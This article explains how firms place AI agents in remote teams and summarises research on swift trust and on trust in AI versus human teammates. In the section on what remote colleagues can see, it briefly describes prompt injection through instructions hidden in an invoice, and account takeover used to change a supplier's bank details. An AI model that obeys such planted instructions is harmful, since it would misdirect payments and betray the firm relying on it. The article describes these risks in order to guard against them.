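# Trust and identity when AI agents join remote teams

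## What changes when a remote teammate is an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and can act through tools and accounts. A simple chatbot returns text and waits for the next question, while an agent can also send an email, open a file or change a record. Firms have begun to give some agents names, job descriptions and inboxes, and to place them in teams alongside people. Many of these teams are remote, so their members work together mainly through chat, documents and video calls. A person who joins one has reason to ask which names in the channel belong to software, who is responsible for what that software does, and how much of its work to accept without checking.

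### From tool to role

The same AI model can be used as a tool or as a "teammate", depending on how the firm arranges the work. An analyst who prompts a tool to draft a memo remains its author and owner. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI employee" for an agent that holds a standing role in an organisation, with access to data, a defined set of tasks or some authority to act. Such an agent produces the work, and people review or approve it.

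One illustration is a finance agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title, a place on the team's workflow chart and monthly performance reviews. Colleagues reach it through a shared inbox or chat thread. When an invoice arrives, Heath Ledger extracts the vendor, amount and due date, matches them to a purchase order and drafts a memo on any discrepancy. It can ask for a missing document or schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run on its own, but a manager must sign off before the firm pays.

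In a simpler example, a remote finance team has ten people and one invoice agent with its own account. The agent prepares 200 invoices a month and messages colleagues when a figure or a supplier's details do not match. It cannot release a payment without a human's approval.

That team is imaginary, but the bank BNY runs something close to it. In October 2025, Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) described software workers with email addresses, logins, human managers and performance reviews. By February 2026, BNY had 134 of them and roughly 48,100 human staff, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Microsoft, which supplies the bank with software and has an interest in the story, puts the number at nearly 140. It describes one agent that reads the vendor address on a cross-border payment,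 works out whether "York" means a place in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, and submits the corrected payment for human review.

Other firms can buy much of this ready-made. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, the documentation for a product still in preview, describes agents that have their own mailboxes and places on the organisational chart, and that colleagues can mention by name in a chat.

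Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, about 30% of them in fully remote jobs. 31% said their organisation's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on organisational or workflow charts. The researchers recruited managers from only two occupations through a professional expert network, and each manager described one employer, so these percentages can't be read as shares of firms. Listing agents on charts was most common in large firms and in technology and financial services. The same managers were later invited to an experiment on whether the "employee" label changes how carefully people check work. Use of agents in any form is wider, at between 23% and 35% of organisations in the surveys that Wiles and colleagues cite, with another 44% planning to follow soon.

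Kropp, Bedard and colleagues at the BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, give two reasons why leaders call AI agents employees, neither related to how well the agents work. Leaders expect the language to make the technology feel less foreign to workers, or to signal the company's ambitions to investors and customers.

Researchers disagree about whether "teammate" is the right word. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024) defines a human-AI team as at least one person and at least one autonomous agent working towards a common goal, where the agent has some control over its own decisions, adaptation or communication. The paper also points out that many of the "AI teammates" in published experiments are better viewed as tools. Findings from those experiments may therefore apply only partly to an agent that holds a role for months and writes to colleagues unprompted.

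### What it means to trust software

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. The definition applies to an "identifiable party" whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. A colleague who cannot tell who is behind an account has no identifiable party to trust, and an agent that writes fluent messages may well seem to act with volition, whether or not it does.

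Trustworthiness, on the other hand, belongs to the party that receives the trust. Mayer and colleagues divided it into ability, benevolence and integrity.

Ability means the skills that make someone effective in a particular domain, and the concept applies easily to software. A team can count how many of the 200 invoices the agent coded correctly. An agent's ability can also be limited to one domain, as a person's can. The paper's example is a skilled technical analyst whom a firm would not send to deal with an important customer. Similarly, an agent that matches invoices well may still write badly to an angry supplier.

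Integrity means following principles that the truster finds acceptable. People judge it partly by whether a party acts consistently and does what it says, and a team can check both in an agent's records. But the agent's principles come from the people who built and configured it, so judging its integrity largely means judging them.

Benevolence is the hardest part of trust to apply to an AI agent. Mayer and colleagues defined it as the trusted party wanting to do good to a particular truster, out of some attachment and apart from any profit motive. In their example, an employee might confess a mistake to a mentor, hoping the mentor would protect them from the consequences. It is hard to see an equivalent in an invoice agent, whose conversations the employer may be able to read. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but warns that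 poorly aligned ones can still behave in undesirable ways. Even if most agents have no hidden agenda, that does not mean they wish their teammates well.

People will rate an AI agent's goodwill if a researcher asks them to. The questionnaire in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant on Reddit, includes the statement "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind." Answers to this item measure how much goodwill people perceive in the assistant, but they cannot show that it has any.

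Philosophers disagree about whether trust can apply to AI. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) repeats the usual philosophical view that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", which many tie to the possibility of betrayal. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dispute. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, and some others agree because AI systems lack emotions or cannot bear responsibility. Their opponents adapt theories of trust to fit machines, or treat trust in AI as a separate kind. A finance team can work without settling the dispute, as long as it remembers that the people who build, run and supervise the agent can certainly have goodwill and bear responsibility.

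Reliance means acting on another's work, whatever one feels about them. Trust and reliance often differ. Baltes and colleagues note that many software developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway, and they list time pressure among the factors that can affect whether people accept a tool's output. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) makes the related point that what people delegate, and how they oversee it afterwards, reveals aspects of oversight that trust ratings only partly capture. For example, an approver who rates the invoice agent as unreliable in a survey but approves everything it submits is relying on it completely.

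Mayer and colleagues observed that people can also cooperate without trust when outside controls remove the risk. The approval step in the invoice example is one such control, and it lets the team work with an agent that nobody trusts with money. It works only if the approver actually checks what they are approving, and it offers little protection against a misleading message to a supplier, because the message needs no approval.

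A firm should therefore want calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how dependable the agent is at the task in hand. The idea comes from Lee and See's work on automation, which Baltes and colleagues summarise. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. Lee and See also asked how much trust changes when a system's capability changes (resolution) and how finely it varies by function and situation (specificity). If the invoice agent rarely errs on domestic bills but often misreads credit notes, an approver with well-calibrated trust would approve the bills quickly and read the credit notes line by line. At BNY, reviewers seem to have trusted an agent too little. According to Microsoft, human reviewers were sending back some of the payment agent's correct responses because they were used to the way people had done the job.

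Philosophers note that trust can be accurate by luck, and that it can rest on good evidence that turns out to be false, as when someone forges performance reports. This matters a good deal for remote colleagues, who depend heavily on reports.

### Four questions that people run together

Suppose the invoice agent's account posts that a supplier has new bank details. A manager approves the next payment, and the money goes to a stranger. The team now has to find out four separate things.

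Authentication means checking that an account or message comes from the party it names. Authorization is the set of permissions attached to an authenticated party. An agent can be authenticated and still have far too much access, for instance if someone gave it the right to edit supplier records when it only needed to read them. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, names both among the identity principles that firms need to apply to agents. It also asks for comment on auditing and on non-repudiation, which means that a party cannot later deny what it did.

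Attribution means establishing who took an action and on whose authority. Biometric Update, reporting on the NIST project, describes tracing an action first to the software identity that performed it and then to the human who delegated the permission. Delegation here means giving an agent limited authority to act for a person or firm. Microsoft's system lets an agent act under its own identity or borrow a user's permissions and act "as if the user is performing" the task. In the second case, a careless log could show only the user's name.

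The last question is who is accountable for what the agent does, which no log can settle. One manager told Wiles's team about an agent named Kevin, and Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that people there discuss errors by saying "Kevin made a mistake." That may correctly identify the source of the error, but it doesn't hold anyone accountable, because Kevin can't suffer consequences. Matthew Kropp, a co-author of the survey paper, told Fortune (2026) that an AI "can't be hired or fired" and that some human has to be responsible for the process. A bad performance review at BNY can lead engineers to retrain or replace the software, but the software has no reason to be careful to avoid one, as a person might.

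In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles proposes that a person should own every agent and answer for what it does wrong. This owner is the responsible person inside the firm, as distinct from the operator, the organisation that configures and runs the agent and may be an outside vendor. Naming someone is not enough, because the colleague who looks like the agent's boss may be unable to switch it off. In Microsoft's scheme, the manager to whom an agent reports on the chart cannot modify or delete it, and those powers belong to owners, sponsors and administrators. Firms do not always have clear lines of ownership for AI more generally, either. Sugue (2026), in *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*, describes a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders in which 37% said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear.

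### What remote colleagues can see

In an office, people can see who sits at which desk and who walks over to ask about an invoice. Remote colleagues rely on text, voice and video, all of which software can now produce. Agents also communicate in the same places as everyone else. In Teams, Microsoft's workplace messaging program, these include chats, channels and meetings, according to a company product notice.

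Remote communication reveals little about whether a teammate is a human or an AI. Schmutz and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which participants who believed they were working with an AI teammate complained that it was difficult to communicate with. The teammate was actually human, and their complaints came from what they had been led to expect.

How an AI agent comes across is also a poor guide to its ability. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that confidence, warmth and apparent empathy can now appear without any demonstrated competence. This is awkward for temporary teams, whose members often have to trust one another before they have seen each other work.

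It helps to keep four situations apart, since they go wrong in different ways.

In the simplest case, everyone knows that the invoice agent is an agent. Microsoft's directory, for example, marks such accounts as agentic. Colleagues still have to work out how far to rely on it and who is responsible for it.

An AI agent on a remote team may pass as a person. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company, HurumoAI, where all the other staff are AI agents. He named two AI "cofounders" Kyle Law and Megan Flores and gave them their own email addresses. Ratliff is open about the experiment, but a stranger who received a message from Megan Flores would have little reason to suspect that the sender was an AI. Authentication does not help, because the message does come from the Megan Flores account. A colleague who mistakes the agent for a person may assume that it has human goodwill and that a person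 will bear the consequences of an error.

A person may also use an agent secretly. The name on the account and the employment contract are correct, and the employee is clearly responsible for the work, but colleagues misjudge whose ability they have been observing. If an accountant on the ten-person team has secretly handed the monthly reconciliation to an agent, the team's confidence in the accountant is based partly on the work of software that nobody else has examined. The firm also may not know what data the accountant has shared with the agent.

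Finally, an impostor may take over a real agent's account. The trust that the invoice agent has earned through months of accurate work then helps the thief, because a request to change a supplier's bank details comes from a familiar name. In Microsoft's system, these accounts cannot have passwords, so an attacker would need the underlying application's credentials or some other way in. Prompt injection is a related attack that does not involve stealing the account. Someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an invoice, and the genuine agent carries them out while correctly authenticated and within its permissions.

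## How do remote workers come to trust people they have never met?

Remote teams often form around a deadline, and within days their members depend on work from people they may never meet. Researchers have found high trust in these temporary teams from the start, before members have seen each other work. They call this swift trust. Knowledge-based trust forms more slowly, as people observe how someone behaves. The research in this section is about human teams, but an AI agent that joins a remote team is just as unfamiliar to its new colleagues, who have to decide how to treat its first messages.

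### Trust on the first day

Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, described teams whose members have to judge one another quickly from whatever information they have. Thompson (2014), in *Swift trust*, reviewed the idea for Canada's defence research agency and listed the conditions for swift trust. The members have little or no history together and don't expect to work together again. They have a short time to finish a complex and unusual task, and each brings a skill that the others need. They also depend on one another moderately. People who hardly depend on each other don't need trust, and people who depend on each other very heavily have "too little data for too high stakes".

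Members of such a team trust each other from the start because they have no time to collect evidence. They rely on expectations formed elsewhere. A film editor assumes that the new camera operator can operate a camera, because the producer probably wouldn't have hired someone who couldn't. In Thompson's summary, members assume that their colleagues gained the necessary skills somewhere else, and they "wade in on trust rather than wait" to learn from experience whom they can rely on. They adjust that trust as they see each other work.

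If members respect the team's leader and believe the leader chose each person carefully, they can trust a stranger because they trust the leader's judgement. Roles help too. Meyerson and colleagues predicted that trust would grow faster when people dealt with one another through their roles than as individuals, and that it would suffer when roles blurred.

The same shortcuts can also produce instant distrust. Thompson describes interviews with Canadian military and civilian staff who had worked together on government missions abroad. Some of the military staff were surprised at how young the civilians were and inferred that they lacked expertise. The civilians felt they had to work very long hours and prove their competence before anyone paid attention to them.

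The 1996 chapter presents a theory based mainly on other people's accounts of temporary work. It does not specify how long a team can last and still count as temporary, or which of the many conditions matter most. Researchers had to test the theory on actual teams.

### Teams that met only online

Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner (1998), in *Is Anybody Out There?*, followed 75 teams of four to six students living in different countries for eight weeks. Early on, members' trust in their team depended most on whether they thought the others had integrity and least on whether they thought them benevolent. Perceived ability mattered less as the weeks went by. Integrity may have mattered most early on because a remote colleague can see whether someone posted a draft on the promised day well before knowing whether the draft is any good.

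Two weeks of trust-building exercises also changed how members saw each other's ability, integrity and benevolence. Trust in these teams therefore depended partly on what members had assumed before they were introduced and partly on what they did together afterward.

The researchers then read the emails of the three teams with the most trust and the three with the least. The high-trust teams used several strategies that the low-trust teams used rarely or never. *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* (Robert, Dennis and Hung, 2009) draws on this study and its successor, and recommends frequent, regular communication that encourages people to share the output of their tasks. For instance, if an analyst posts an unfinished spreadsheet every evening, colleagues can judge the work as it develops instead of waiting a week for a perfect file. However, a comparison of six teams can't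 show whether the strategies or the trust came first. People may also write more often because they already trust their readers.

Jarvenpaa and Leidner continued this work in *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams* (1999), a set of case studies of teams that shared a project and had no practical way to communicate except by computer. They concluded that such teams may experience swift trust but that it appears "very fragile and temporal". According to the 1996 theory, by contrast, swift trust should survive small disappointments because busy people have no time to dwell on them.

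Distance may explain the difference. In an office, people may be able to see that a colleague who hasn't replied to a message is on the phone. Online, they see only that no reply has come, and Robert and colleagues cite research suggesting that slow responses can lead people to assume the worst about their teammates. People relying on swift trust also have no shared history that would make a charitable explanation seem likely.

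The effects of trust also seem to change over a team's life. *Toward Contextualized Theories of Trust*, another pair of studies of virtual teams, found that members' early beliefs about each other directly raised their trust in the team and their sense of its cohesion. Later, trust acted indirectly, by changing how strongly the team's communication was related to members' opinions of the results.

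### From first impressions to observed behaviour

Robert and colleagues combined swift and knowledge-based trust in a two-stage model. At first, when a person knows nothing about how a new teammate behaves, they sort the teammate into a category, such as a profession or a gender, and combine their opinion of that category with their general disposition to trust people. They weigh the resulting belief about the teammate against how risky the project seems. If trust outweighs risk, they are more willing to rely on the teammate.

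Once remote workers have seen a teammate work, they stop relying on the reasons for their first judgement and instead judge the person's ability, integrity and benevolence. But the first judgement still has some influence on how they interpret what they see.

The researchers tested the model on 203 business undergraduates at an American university, using short fictional scenarios. Each student first took a sham test of "perceptual style" based on optical illusions. The researchers told every student, regardless of their answers, that they were "grounding-oriented". The students then read about a group project with three fictional students and rated how much they trusted each one. One of the three, Tom, was also "grounding-oriented", while Jane and Peter had a different label.

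Next, the students read the three team members' exchanges during the project. Some read them as face-to-face meetings and others as emails, with the same wording. Peter did skilled work, but he was late and showed no concern for the team. Jane kept her promises but made mistakes. Tom cared about everyone but got little done. The students then rated all three again, imagining that they would work with them on a similar project.

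The results are standardised coefficients, where 0.3 means that people who are one standard deviation higher on one measure tend to be about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the other, allowing for the other factors in the model. Before the students knew how the characters behaved, their trust depended on their own disposition to trust (0.317) and their bias towards "grounding-oriented" people (0.132). After they had read the exchange, both effects were close to zero, and trust depended on perceived ability (0.422), integrity (0.298) and, less strongly, benevolence (0.138).

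The students' initial willingness to rely on a character still predicted their later willingness, with a coefficient of 0.217. Robert and colleagues take this as evidence that first judgements linger. The link may also partly reflect how people answer questionnaires, since someone who gives generous scores at the start of a 45-minute session will probably do the same at the end.

The paper describes first impressions of teammates as "often wildly inaccurate". Its experiment could not measure accuracy, because the characters were fictional and had no true level of trustworthiness. It did show that people will use worthless information when they have nothing better, since the meaningless "grounding-oriented" label still affected trust. The paper points out that real categories such as race, gender or occupation may have much stronger effects. A newcomer whom colleagues misjudge on the first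 day can find it harder to win them over with good work.

Before reading the exchange, students who expected the team to communicate by email also rated the project as riskier than those who expected meetings, at 3.43 on average against 2.69. The gap was smaller after they read it, at 4.17 against 3.75. Describing a team as remote was enough to make it seem riskier, but the description mattered less once people had some behaviour to judge.

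These students never emailed the characters or depended on them for a grade. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which vignette studies and other studies of reactions to decisions gave almost identical correlations, which is some reassurance. But reading a tidy transcript in one sitting is easier than piecing together a colleague's habits from messages scattered over two months. In the 75 international teams, people's disposition to trust had the same influence throughout the project, whereas in the vignettes its influence disappeared after a few pages of reading. The switch to knowledge-based trust may well be slower and less complete in real remote teams.

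### Which first impressions matter most

The vignettes tested only two things that might lead people to trust a stranger. Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2021) compared seven in *How to create trust quickly*. They asked 172 project managers to rate how much they had trusted their teammates' benevolence, ability and integrity in the early stages of their last completed project. The managers also answered questions about each possible basis for that trust. The table shows the standardised coefficients, with asterisks marking those statistically distinguishable from zero.

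| Basis of swift trust | Benevolence | Ability | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear roles | 0.24* | 0.50* | 0.45* |
| Expecting to work together again | 0.43* | 0.29* | 0.31* |
| Reputation | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.05 |
| Qualifications and professional memberships | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Disposition to trust people | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Putting teammates "on the spot" early | −0.19* | −0.07 | −0.05 |
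| Trusting until better evidence arrived | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

Only clear roles and the prospect of working together again predicted all three kinds of trust. Both are largely settled when a team forms, so Kroeger and colleagues advise managers to define and communicate everyone's role before the members first meet. A teammate's reputation helped convince people of their competence but not of their honesty or goodwill. Managers who had deliberately tested their teammates early on reported less trust in those teammates' goodwill. The testing may have alienated the teammates, or the managers may have tested them because they already had doubts.

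The finding about future work is a problem for the original theory. Thompson lists not expecting to meet again as a defining feature of teams where swift trust appears. But Meyerson and colleagues also predicted that trust would develop faster in a small labour pool, where workers are more vulnerable. People in a small industry are likely to meet again or hear about each other, so they have a reason to behave well. The survey fits this prediction better.

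The findings also differ on disposition to trust. It was the strongest influence on the students' first impressions, but it made no difference among the project managers once the analysis accounted for the other bases of trust. The students had almost nothing else to go on, while the managers usually knew who was responsible for what and had some idea whether they would see their teammates again.

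A serious weakness of the survey is that managers answered it after the project had ended. A manager whose teammates turned out well may remember trusting them from the start, remember the roles as clear and look forward to working with them again, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Most of the managers also saw many of their teammates regularly in person, so the survey is not specifically about remote work.

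A small field study at Boeing found no evidence that knowing teammates' roles helped trust to develop. *The Impact of Prior Knowledge on Team Development* (Handel, Jackson and Murray, 2009) reports on surveys of newly formed teams, repeated after four to six weeks. Knowing the team's tools seemed to help a little, while employees who had been at the company longer developed slightly less trust. The paper calls its findings inconclusive, and suitable teams were hard to find because Boeing usually put together people who already knew each other and worked in the same place. The study measured how trust changed over several weeks, so clear roles could still help on the first day, as the project managers' answers suggest.

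Researchers don't always mean the same thing by trust. In *Trust in Virtual Teams*, Hacker, Johnson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 124 articles and found a "startling lack of clarity" about what trust means in this setting, so comparing effect sizes across studies is risky.

### What can an AI agent borrow?

None of these studies involved AI agents, so the comparison with agents here is inferred from research on people. Robert and colleagues list five sources of borrowed trust that a newcomer might benefit from: a role, rules, a third party's recommendation, the truster's own disposition and the category the newcomer belongs to. Suppose an accountant joins the ten-person finance team in the same week as the invoice agent, and their colleagues have seen neither of them work.

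Thompson quotes the organisational researcher Roderick Kramer, who argued that people trust the "system of expertise" behind a role more than the person in it. For an accountant, that system includes training, exams and employers who would not keep someone who could not do the job. But anyone configuring an agent can call it "Accounts Payable Specialist" in a few seconds. The title is informative only if someone has tested the agent on work like the team's, such as several hundred of last year's invoices, including the difficult ones.

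The firm can still give an agent a clear role by writing down which invoices it handles, whom it should message about a discrepancy and what it must leave alone. If clear roles help because they make people predictable, they should also help colleagues know what to expect from the agent. This benefit would fade if people began asking it to draft contracts or forecast cash flow simply because it produces an answer.

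Rules may give the team more reason to trust the agent than the accountant. A new accountant has signed a contract and knows that breaking the firm's policies could get them fired, but may still be able to break them. The invoice agent cannot release a payment as long as the restriction on its account works. However, an experienced accountant probably knows to phone a supplier who suddenly changes bank details, even if no policy mentions it. The team can't assume that the agent will make a similar check unless someone has set it up to do so and tested it.

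A recommendation lets people extend trust from someone they know to someone they don't. If a respected former colleague vouches for an accountant, that colleague is describing the same person who will do the work, and risks some embarrassment if the praise is wrong. Another department's praise for its invoice agent is harder to rely on, because the team's agent may have the same name and supplier but have different instructions or permissions, or handle different types of invoice. The supplier may recommend the agent too, but it has an interest in the sale. Ratings and past performance could partly replace personal acquaintance, but only if they describe the agent the team is getting. A more useful recommendation would come from a finance manager who chose the agent, tested it on the team's own invoices and can explain where it failed.

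Disposition to trust is a trait of the person doing the trusting. Researchers measured it with questions that were all about human beings, such as whether most people tell the truth about the limits of their knowledge. A colleague who readily trusts people may still be wary of software, or the other way round. Experiments with AI teammates can test this directly, unlike studies of human teams.

Colleagues can categorize both newcomers, but the category gives them less relevant information about the agent. They may group the accountant with people who share their profession or employer, and they have met many such people. They may group the agent with other "AI", which they know from using chatbots at home and reading the news. They can infer little from that about how well this agent matches invoices to purchase orders. Colleagues may also respond to a label such as "teammate". The students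 in the vignette experiment responded to a meaningless label they shared with a fictional character, so calling the agent a teammate could plausibly raise trust even if its work stayed the same.

The prospect of working together again was among the strongest predictors in the survey of project managers, though it is not one of the five sources. The accountant has a career at stake and may need a reference from these colleagues in three years. The agent has no career, but its supplier wants the firm to renew the contract, and the responsible person inside the firm has a reputation to protect. These incentives can still encourage careful work, but only if the supplier and the responsible person learn of the agent's errors. If colleagues quietly correct the mistakes and never report them, neither has much reason to act.

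People may also behave better because others trust them. Kroeger and colleagues trace this idea to the 1996 chapter, which suggested that treating teammates as trustworthy can be self-fulfilling. Their survey found no sign of this effect among project managers. We have even less reason to expect it with the invoice agent, because approving its work without checking it does not make the next invoice more accurate.

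The agent does have an advantage in how quickly colleagues can replace borrowed trust with knowledge. The team can check a sample of its invoices against the original documents within days, while the accountant might need several months to produce as much comparable evidence. In the vignette experiment, benevolence had the smallest influence on trust once people had seen some behaviour, and it is also the quality that applies least well to software. First impressions may still affect how colleagues interpret the evidence. A manager who was impressed by the agent on its first day might dismiss a misread credit note as a one-off, while a colleague who never wanted it might treat the same error as proof that software can't do the job.

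## Do people trust an AI teammate as readily as a human one?

People trusted an AI teammate less than a human one in some experiments and about as much in others. Researchers gave some participants a human teammate and others an AI teammate, then asked both groups how much they trusted their teammate. Where participants trusted the AI less, they sometimes doubted its competence and sometimes its goodwill.

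### When a person plays the AI

Many of these experiments use the management researcher Daniel McAllister's distinction between cognitive and affective trust. Cognitive trust is confidence that a colleague is capable and reliable. Affective trust is faith in a colleague's good intentions, and it grows out of care and closeness. Someone on the finance team might have plenty of cognitive trust in the invoice agent but no affective trust. They would accept its totals, but they wouldn't tell it that they were struggling with the quarter-end accounts.

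*Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) reports two experiments with students who communicated only by text chat. In one, 247 pairs planned a fitness app for a fictional smartphone company. One student was the designer and the other the software developer, and each had information the other needed. The pairs made twelve decisions in two rounds of up to 20 minutes.

The researchers told some pairs that the developer was an AI. The developer was actually another student, because AI could not yet hold a natural enough conversation when the study took place. Psychologists call this setup the Wizard of Oz method. Every developer, whether "AI" or human, practised the same rules for writing messages, including sticking to the facts and avoiding emotion, so the designers in both groups read messages in much the same style.

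After the second round, designers rated their cognitive trust in their partner at 3.95 out of 5 if they believed the partner was an AI and 4.25 if they knew it was a person. This gap of about 0.36 standard deviations is fairly small. Affective trust hardly differed, and the two kinds of pair did about equally well at the task.

The other experiment added a marketing expert to each team and studied 106 teams of three. The developer's two colleagues reported almost the same cognitive trust in an "AI" developer as in a human one.

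The same researchers also studied an imagined teammate in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024). The 127 participants, most of them students, read about a five-person team organising an author's book tour but did no teamwork themselves. The team's data analyst had moved to another project, and participants read a profile of the replacement, described as either a "data analyst" or a "data analyst AI agent". The profiles were otherwise the same.

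The table gives average trust on a five-point scale. Asterisks mark the gaps that are statistically significant.

| Experiment | Cognitive trust: AI | Cognitive trust: human | Affective trust: AI | Affective trust: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, AI played by a student | 3.95 | 4.25* | 3.40 | 3.51 |
| Teams of three, AI played by a student | 3.93 | 3.95 | 3.21 | 3.44 |
| Imagined new colleague | 4.24 | 4.28 | 3.58 | 4.02* |

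The results for the imagined colleague were the opposite of those for the pairs. People were as confident in the AI analyst's competence as in the human's, but their affective trust in it was about 0.54 standard deviations lower. They also rated it less trustworthy overall (3.75, against 4.02 for the human).

One reason may be that the profiles told readers the analyst was competent and nothing happened to make them doubt it, while the pairs had to judge competence from a conversation. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that people may expect more of an AI teammate and rate it lower when it disappoints them. The rule against emotional messages may also explain why affective trust barely differed among the pairs, since it gave the human developers little chance to seem warm.

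Asking people to imagine a teammate can show what they expect when they first hear about a new colleague, but not what they will do once they depend on that colleague. The book-tour study tried to measure behaviour by asking how the team should divide its tasks and deal with a change of plan. The answers were similar for the human and AI analysts, but they described intentions and concerned the whole team more than the newcomer. The average score was only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, so an AI had little room to score lower.

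Studies with a simulated teammate, in which a person writes the messages but participants believe they come from an AI, are closer to real work. They measure the effect of that belief, but not how people respond to what agents actually do, such as answering within seconds or stating a wrong figure fluently.

Doubts about machines are probably not the whole explanation, because the students in the pairs who played the AI also trusted their partners less than the other developers did, even though they knew their partners were human. Their cognitive trust averaged 3.92, compared with 4.17 for the other developers, and their affective trust averaged 3.29, compared with 3.59. Perhaps the designers wrote more curtly to a supposed AI, or perhaps it is hard to feel close to someone while pretending to be software.

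The questionnaires may also separate cognitive and affective trust less clearly than the definitions do. The paper on pairs and threes gives "I can freely share my ideas, feelings, and hopes" as an example of a cognitive item, though it sounds much more like affective trust. Answers on the two scales were also strongly correlated, at 0.65.

### Does a second human make the difference?

Georganta and Ulfert suggest that a person paired with an AI may find it hard to think of the two of them as a group. The designers in mixed pairs identified less with their team (4.66 against 5.23 on a seven-point scale), but the gap disappeared in the teams of three.

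A second human might also help because people watch how their colleagues treat a newcomer. *You, Me, and the AI* proposes that employees' trust in an AI teammate depends partly on how trustworthy a human teammate seems to find it. If the senior accountant in the finance team forwards the agent's memos without comment, others may conclude that the memos are reliable. That could be a sensible shortcut if the accountant has checked them, but otherwise the team ends up trusting the agent without anyone having evidence that it is reliable.

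Team size may not have made any difference, though. The gap in cognitive trust fell from 0.30 points in pairs to 0.02 in teams of three, but by a rough calculation from the published averages, that change falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap in affective trust in teams of three was 0.23 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. Measured in standard deviations, that is nearly as large as the statistically significant gap in cognitive trust in pairs. With only 106 teams, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

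In a laboratory study with a different design, the psychologist Greta Ontrup and her colleagues found that an AI did weaken a team of three (*Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming*, 2026). Two people worked together for 20 minutes, and then either another human or an AI joined them for a second round. The analysis covered 67 teams and 134 participants. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where Ontrup works, describes the tasks as creative brainstorming.

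Teams that an AI had joined were less cohesive, meaning that members felt less connected to one another. Members also identified less with the team, and they identified less with the AI than with their human teammates. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished, did not differ significantly.

Ontrup and colleagues also found that members' trust in the team and ratings of its performance statistically accounted for part of the link between adding an AI and weaker cohesion and identification. The AI may have lowered people's trust in the team, which then made them feel less connected. Or people may have felt less connected first and given lower trust ratings as a result. It is hard to distinguish these explanations with this kind of analysis.

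This contradicts the fitness-app experiment, in which teams of three identified with their team equally whether or not they had an AI. The difference may be due to when the AI joined. The fitness-app teams had the "AI" from the start, while in the brainstorming study two people had already started to work as a pair, so they could compare working with and without it. A firm that adds an invoice agent to an existing finance team is closer to the brainstorming study, though its staff would have months to get used to the agent, while the participants had 20 minutes.

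### Working with a language-model agent

Ju and Aral (2026) used a real agent in *Collaborating with AI Agents*. In October 2024 they recruited 2,234 people in the United States to write advertisements for a think tank's annual report. 976 worked with another person, and 1,258 worked with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model much weaker than those available now. Each pair shared an editable page and a chat window for 40 minutes. The agent could see the page, send messages, rewrite text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished advertisement.

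The participants made 11,024 advertisements. People working with an agent produced 50% more per worker than those with a human partner. But a human pair's output was divided between two people, and two humans together still submitted more than one human with an agent. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each submission, which may have slowed them down. Because nobody worked alone, the experiment can't show how much more a person produced with an agent than they would have alone.

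A separate group of people rated the results on a seven-point scale. They scored the text about 0.33 points higher when an agent had helped, and the images about 0.13 points lower. The advertisements written with agents were also more alike. The researchers ran a sample of 2,000 as paid advertising on the social network X, where they appeared nearly five million times. Advertisements made with and without agents performed about equally well.

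Participants also sent 62% more messages to an agent than to a human. With an agent, the share of messages about the content or organisation of the work was 25% higher, and the share of social and emotional messages was 18% lower. People told the agent what image they wanted, while with a human partner they were more likely to apologise for a delay or discuss which colour would look better.

In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of these social messages submitted more advertisements, and those who wrote mostly about the task submitted fewer. With agents, by contrast, task-focused messages were associated with better text and images. These are correlations, so telling people to chat less with an agent would not necessarily improve their work. But they suggest that people can get good results from an agent without first building the rapport that human teammates often need.

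### Why delegation is not the same as trust

Ju and Aral measured delegation, which they defined as the share of the text that a participant's partner wrote. They did not ask participants about trust. Delegation averaged 58% with an agent and 50% with a human, which the paper reports as 17% more delegation. Participants also made 62% fewer direct edits to the text when their partner was an agent.

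Delegation scores for human pairs average 50% by definition, so that figure doesn't show how those people felt. If one partner writes 80% of the text, the other writes 20%, and their scores still average 50%. The score for agents also depends on how active the software was. The system prompted the agent every ten seconds to consider acting, so it could write a paragraph nobody had asked for, and the participant might keep it because it was good enough. That would count as delegation even though the participant never decided to hand anything over.

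Still, participants chose to submit advertisements containing the agent's text, so in that sense they relied on it. This doesn't necessarily mean they trusted it, because people have other reasons to let an agent do the writing. They don't have to worry that it will feel overworked or expect a favour in return. Typing is tiring, and these participants had 40 minutes and a chance at a $100 prize that depended partly on how many advertisements they made.

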